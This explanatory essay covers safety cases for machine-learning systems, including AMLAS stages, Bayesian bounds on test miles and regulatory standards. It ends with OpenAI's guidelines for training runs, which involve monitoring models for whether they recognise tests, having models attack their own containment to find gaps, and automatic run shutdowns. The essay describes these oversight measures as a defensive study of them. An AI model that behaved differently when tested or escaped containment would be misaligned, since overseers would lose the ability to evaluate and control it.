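Engineers who have to approve a self-driving car may have a test score, a proof about one network, a runtime monitor and some experience with similar cars. None of these alone shows that the car is safe enough, so a safety case is written to explain how they support that conclusion together. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses "acceptably safe", which makes it clearer that somebody has to decide how much risk to accept.

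### From the claim down to the test score

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this car is safe enough at pedestrian crossings". Engineers split that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check, then support the smallest claims with evidence. They often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols.

In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car's detection component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing in their correct positions when the car is 50 metres away. Testers need a measurable definition of "correct", so the engineers require every box that the network draws around a pedestrian to be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A network that never drew a box would satisfy this requirement, so the engineers also need a limit on missed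 pedestrians.

Suppose the network meets both limits on 10,000 test images. That result supports one claim near the bottom of the tree. To get from there to the crossing, the engineers also have to argue that

- the car can brake correctly when the boxes are this accurate,
- the test images resemble the crossings where the car will drive,
- the people who labelled the images drew their own boxes correctly, and
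- the network in the car is the one that passed the test.

A better score strengthens none of these four claims. If the engineers have 95 percent confidence in each of the five claims, their confidence that all five hold could be as low as 75 percent.

### Six stages for a learned component

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building this part of a safety case during the component's development. Each of its six stages ends with a piece of the argument, based on a reusable pattern.

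In the first stage, engineers work out how the component could contribute to a hazard and what it must do to prevent that. A hand-coded backup or a person who checks the output can reduce what the component has to achieve, but engineers must allow for people's tendency to trust automated answers too readily. They also have to describe the environment. For instance, models that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 were highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which varied with the number of free beds. Engineers can base the acceptable level of risk on the performance of an existing system, a safety standard or the advice of people who know the setting well.

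The second stage turns these needs into measurable requirements, as with the boxes around pedestrians. For a cancer-screening system, the requirements would include rates of correct and false alarms. Engineers would set these rates based on how well human experts do and how closely a clinician checks the results.

The third stage concerns data. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, illustrate the four properties that engineers have to consider:

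| Property | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The camera that collects the images is the same model as the one on the finished system |
| Accuracy | At least three experts check the label of every skin-lesion image |
| Balance | A year-round weather predictor has about as many examples from each month |
| Completeness | A security camera's data include both day and night |

The engineers must then justify in writing why these requirements are sufficient. They collect separate data for development, the developers' own tests and verification, and keep the verification data from the developers, which avoids the problems of a reused test set.

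In the fourth stage, the developers train the component and log their choices. In the fifth, every safety requirement needs at least one independent check, which may be a test, a formal proof or both. If engineers use a proof, they still have to argue that the property they proved matches the requirement. In the last stage, they install the component, test it with the rest of the system in realistic scenarios and record its erroneous behaviour. After a failure at any point, they may have to go back and collect different data or rewrite a requirement.

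The method covers only the component. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the requirements passed down from the whole system are right, and leave the evidence for this to the system's safety case. They also set no pass mark. They were still planning case studies when they published the guidance, so it was based on reasoning, without data on whether components built this way fail less often.

### Components that learn by trial and error

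Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for components trained on a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a component learns by acting, usually in a simulator, and receiving a reward that depends on the outcome. Imrie and colleagues adapt AMLAS to this kind of training.

Whether a single action is safe often depends on what the component does next, so requirements are judged over whole sequences of actions. There is also no fixed data set to inspect, so the third stage instead produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, which an independent team writes. The four data properties then apply to the simulator, which must reproduce the real physics and cover the conditions the system will meet.

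Their example is a small delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal. It must arrive before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 60 percent. It must not spend more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo. The third requirement is that it will not collide with an obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1", which presumably means at most one collision in ten missions. (A verification team would need clearer wording.)

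On that reading, the zero-failure bound requires only 29 missions without a collision for 95 percent confidence. But the requirement about dangerous zones allows no exceptions, so test runs can reveal a violation but can't prove that the vehicle will always comply. The engineers would need a proof about the vehicle's behaviour, a backup that forces the vehicle out of the zone in time, or a reworded requirement that allows a small failure rate.

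### Turning prior confidence into miles

Assessors usually combine test results with other evidence by judgement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do part of this by calculation, using conservative Bayesian inference. Salako and Muhammad later applied the same method to monitors.

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing and then updates these probabilities with the results. When failures are very rare, the answer depends heavily on that starting point, and nobody can justify it in full detail. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less:

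Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ

Here X is the chance of a fatal accident per mile, ε is the developers' target for X, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that they reached it. The assessor also sets a lower limit on X, since even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre.

Many sets of starting probabilities fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the end. If the car has driven n miles without a death, the least favourable choice puts all of θ exactly at ε, the worst value that still meets the target. It puts the remaining probability just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to claim, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a good one. The confidence that X is at most p is then

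θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and make ε a hundred times smaller. An assessor with 90 percent prior confidence starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour. For 95 percent confidence the odds must be 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 19/9. This takes

n ≈ ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

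without a death. The bound from testing alone requires 275 million. The first and third rows below are from the paper, and the other two follow from the formula:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The 95 percent figure means something different in each approach. Testing alone rules out death rates that would make such a clean record unlikely, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that the car meets the limit, given the assessor's beliefs and the record.

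The source of θ matters a great deal because, as the last row shows, an assessor who is already 95 percent confident needs no road test. This is an extreme form of Littlewood and Strigini's point about prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ partly on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Assessors can also draw on experience, by checking how many earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. For driverless cars that record is still short. Even so, under this method no number of clean miles will support a claim better than ε.

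The conservative calculation requires far more miles once a death has occurred. If a fleet has had 43 deaths and its developers want to claim a rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, the conventional analysis requires about 5 billion miles. The conservative one requires 79 billion, even with 90 percent prior confidence. As with Salako and Muhammad's monitor, the least favourable assumption is now that a good car would be almost perfect, here with a death rate at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Each death then adds roughly 1.8 billion miles to the requirement. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the total would fall to about 45 billion miles, whereas the choice of floor made no difference when there were no deaths.

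Zhao and colleagues also consider what happens when developers release a new version. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that version B is at least as safe, B needs no miles of its own. At 99 percent certainty, B needs about 19 million miles, and at 80 percent about 170 million, which is more than A needed. In the worst case that the assessor's doubt allows, A is nearly perfect and B is slightly too dangerous. A long clean record for A makes that case more likely, so beyond some point, each additional death-free mile by A increases the number of miles B needs. The same calculation applies to an unchanged car that moves to another city.

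The assumptions that give the lowest confidence that a limit is met don't give the highest expected death rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses them to estimate that rate will be too optimistic.

### What standards and laws require

The main texts for cars, aircraft and medical devices require evidence about risks, data and the development process, but they don't set one minimum accuracy for all learned components. They differ in who checks the evidence.

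For cars, ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system overlooking a cyclist. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet. A fixed test set contributes little to the argument about those unidentified scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, adds guidance for AI in vehicles, including how to manage data sets and build a safety argument for the AI system. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres the assessment on the safety case and requires an independent assessor to examine it.

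Aviation authorities traditionally expect developers to trace each piece of software back to a requirement, but they can't do this for the individual weights of a neural network. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that proposes "learning assurance" instead. Applicants define the operational design domain, justify their data and provide evidence of how well the component will perform on inputs outside its training data. The guidance isn't binding, and it covers systems that assist people or work with them. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have also worked on a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation (ARP6983/ED-324).

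Most medical devices that need clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) get it by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Retraining complicates this, because the evidence concerns the version that the FDA reviewed. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA explains how a manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release versions that follow it without a new application. The safety of those versions depends on how good the tests are, and hospitals may still find, as they did with Epic's sepsis model, that performance varies from site to site.

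Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act of 2024 will require providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, use sufficiently representative data, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act gives no numbers. Providers may check their own compliance for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. Cars and aircraft remain largely under their own approval laws.

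### A safety case for a training run

Developers of the largest language models have begun to borrow the idea. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are harder to build than in aviation or nuclear power because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

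Feakins and colleagues define a safety case as an argument about deployment. OpenAI's safety case comes earlier, which makes sense because one completed just before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, says the documentation must cover training, containment of the model and live monitoring. Test results are part of the evidence about training, and The Indian Express reports that developers should also track whether models recognise tests and should set thresholds that block a run. To find gaps in containment, they should have the newest models attack the isolated environment under a separate safety analysis. The run stops automatically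 if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, a rule that addresses the missed warnings before the July incident.

A safety case can also stop being valid. 卜 writes that the guidelines require OpenAI to have a plan ready to pause every affected run as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. During training, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain then that the model will behave as intended.

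In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement if OpenAI carries them out, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that the approach depends on listing the risks, and the list may be incomplete. Safety cases for cars have the same weakness, but a sufficiently advanced AI system might look for hazards its engineers missed, which a car can't do.

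### Arguments written to persuade

The people who write a safety case usually want to sell or use the system, and by definition they are trying to be compelling. They can choose flattering tests, leave out an awkward hazard or bury a weak assumption in hundreds of pages. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that assessors should look for ways it could be unsafe.

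Defenders of safety cases can reply that a bare test score also persuades people, with more of the reasoning left hidden. A safety case at least sets out the claim, the evidence and the steps between them, so critics can challenge them. Hawkins and colleagues want assumptions and uncertainties stated at every stage of the argument. In the conservative Bayesian method, even an overconfident assessor must state their confidence as a value of θ, and others can ask where that value came from. This helps only if someone competent reads the case and has the power to reject it.

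OpenAI's guidelines are meant to provide this inside the company. As 卜 describes them, another team member looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

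A colleague's dissent is useful only if the colleague feels free to be blunt. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. They write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and that safety work at OpenAI depends on close cooperation with outside experts. The letter gives one side of a dispute and doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But their concern applies to any review of a developer's work by its own staff. Outside reviewers have less to fear from the developer, though they still depend on it for access to the models and records.
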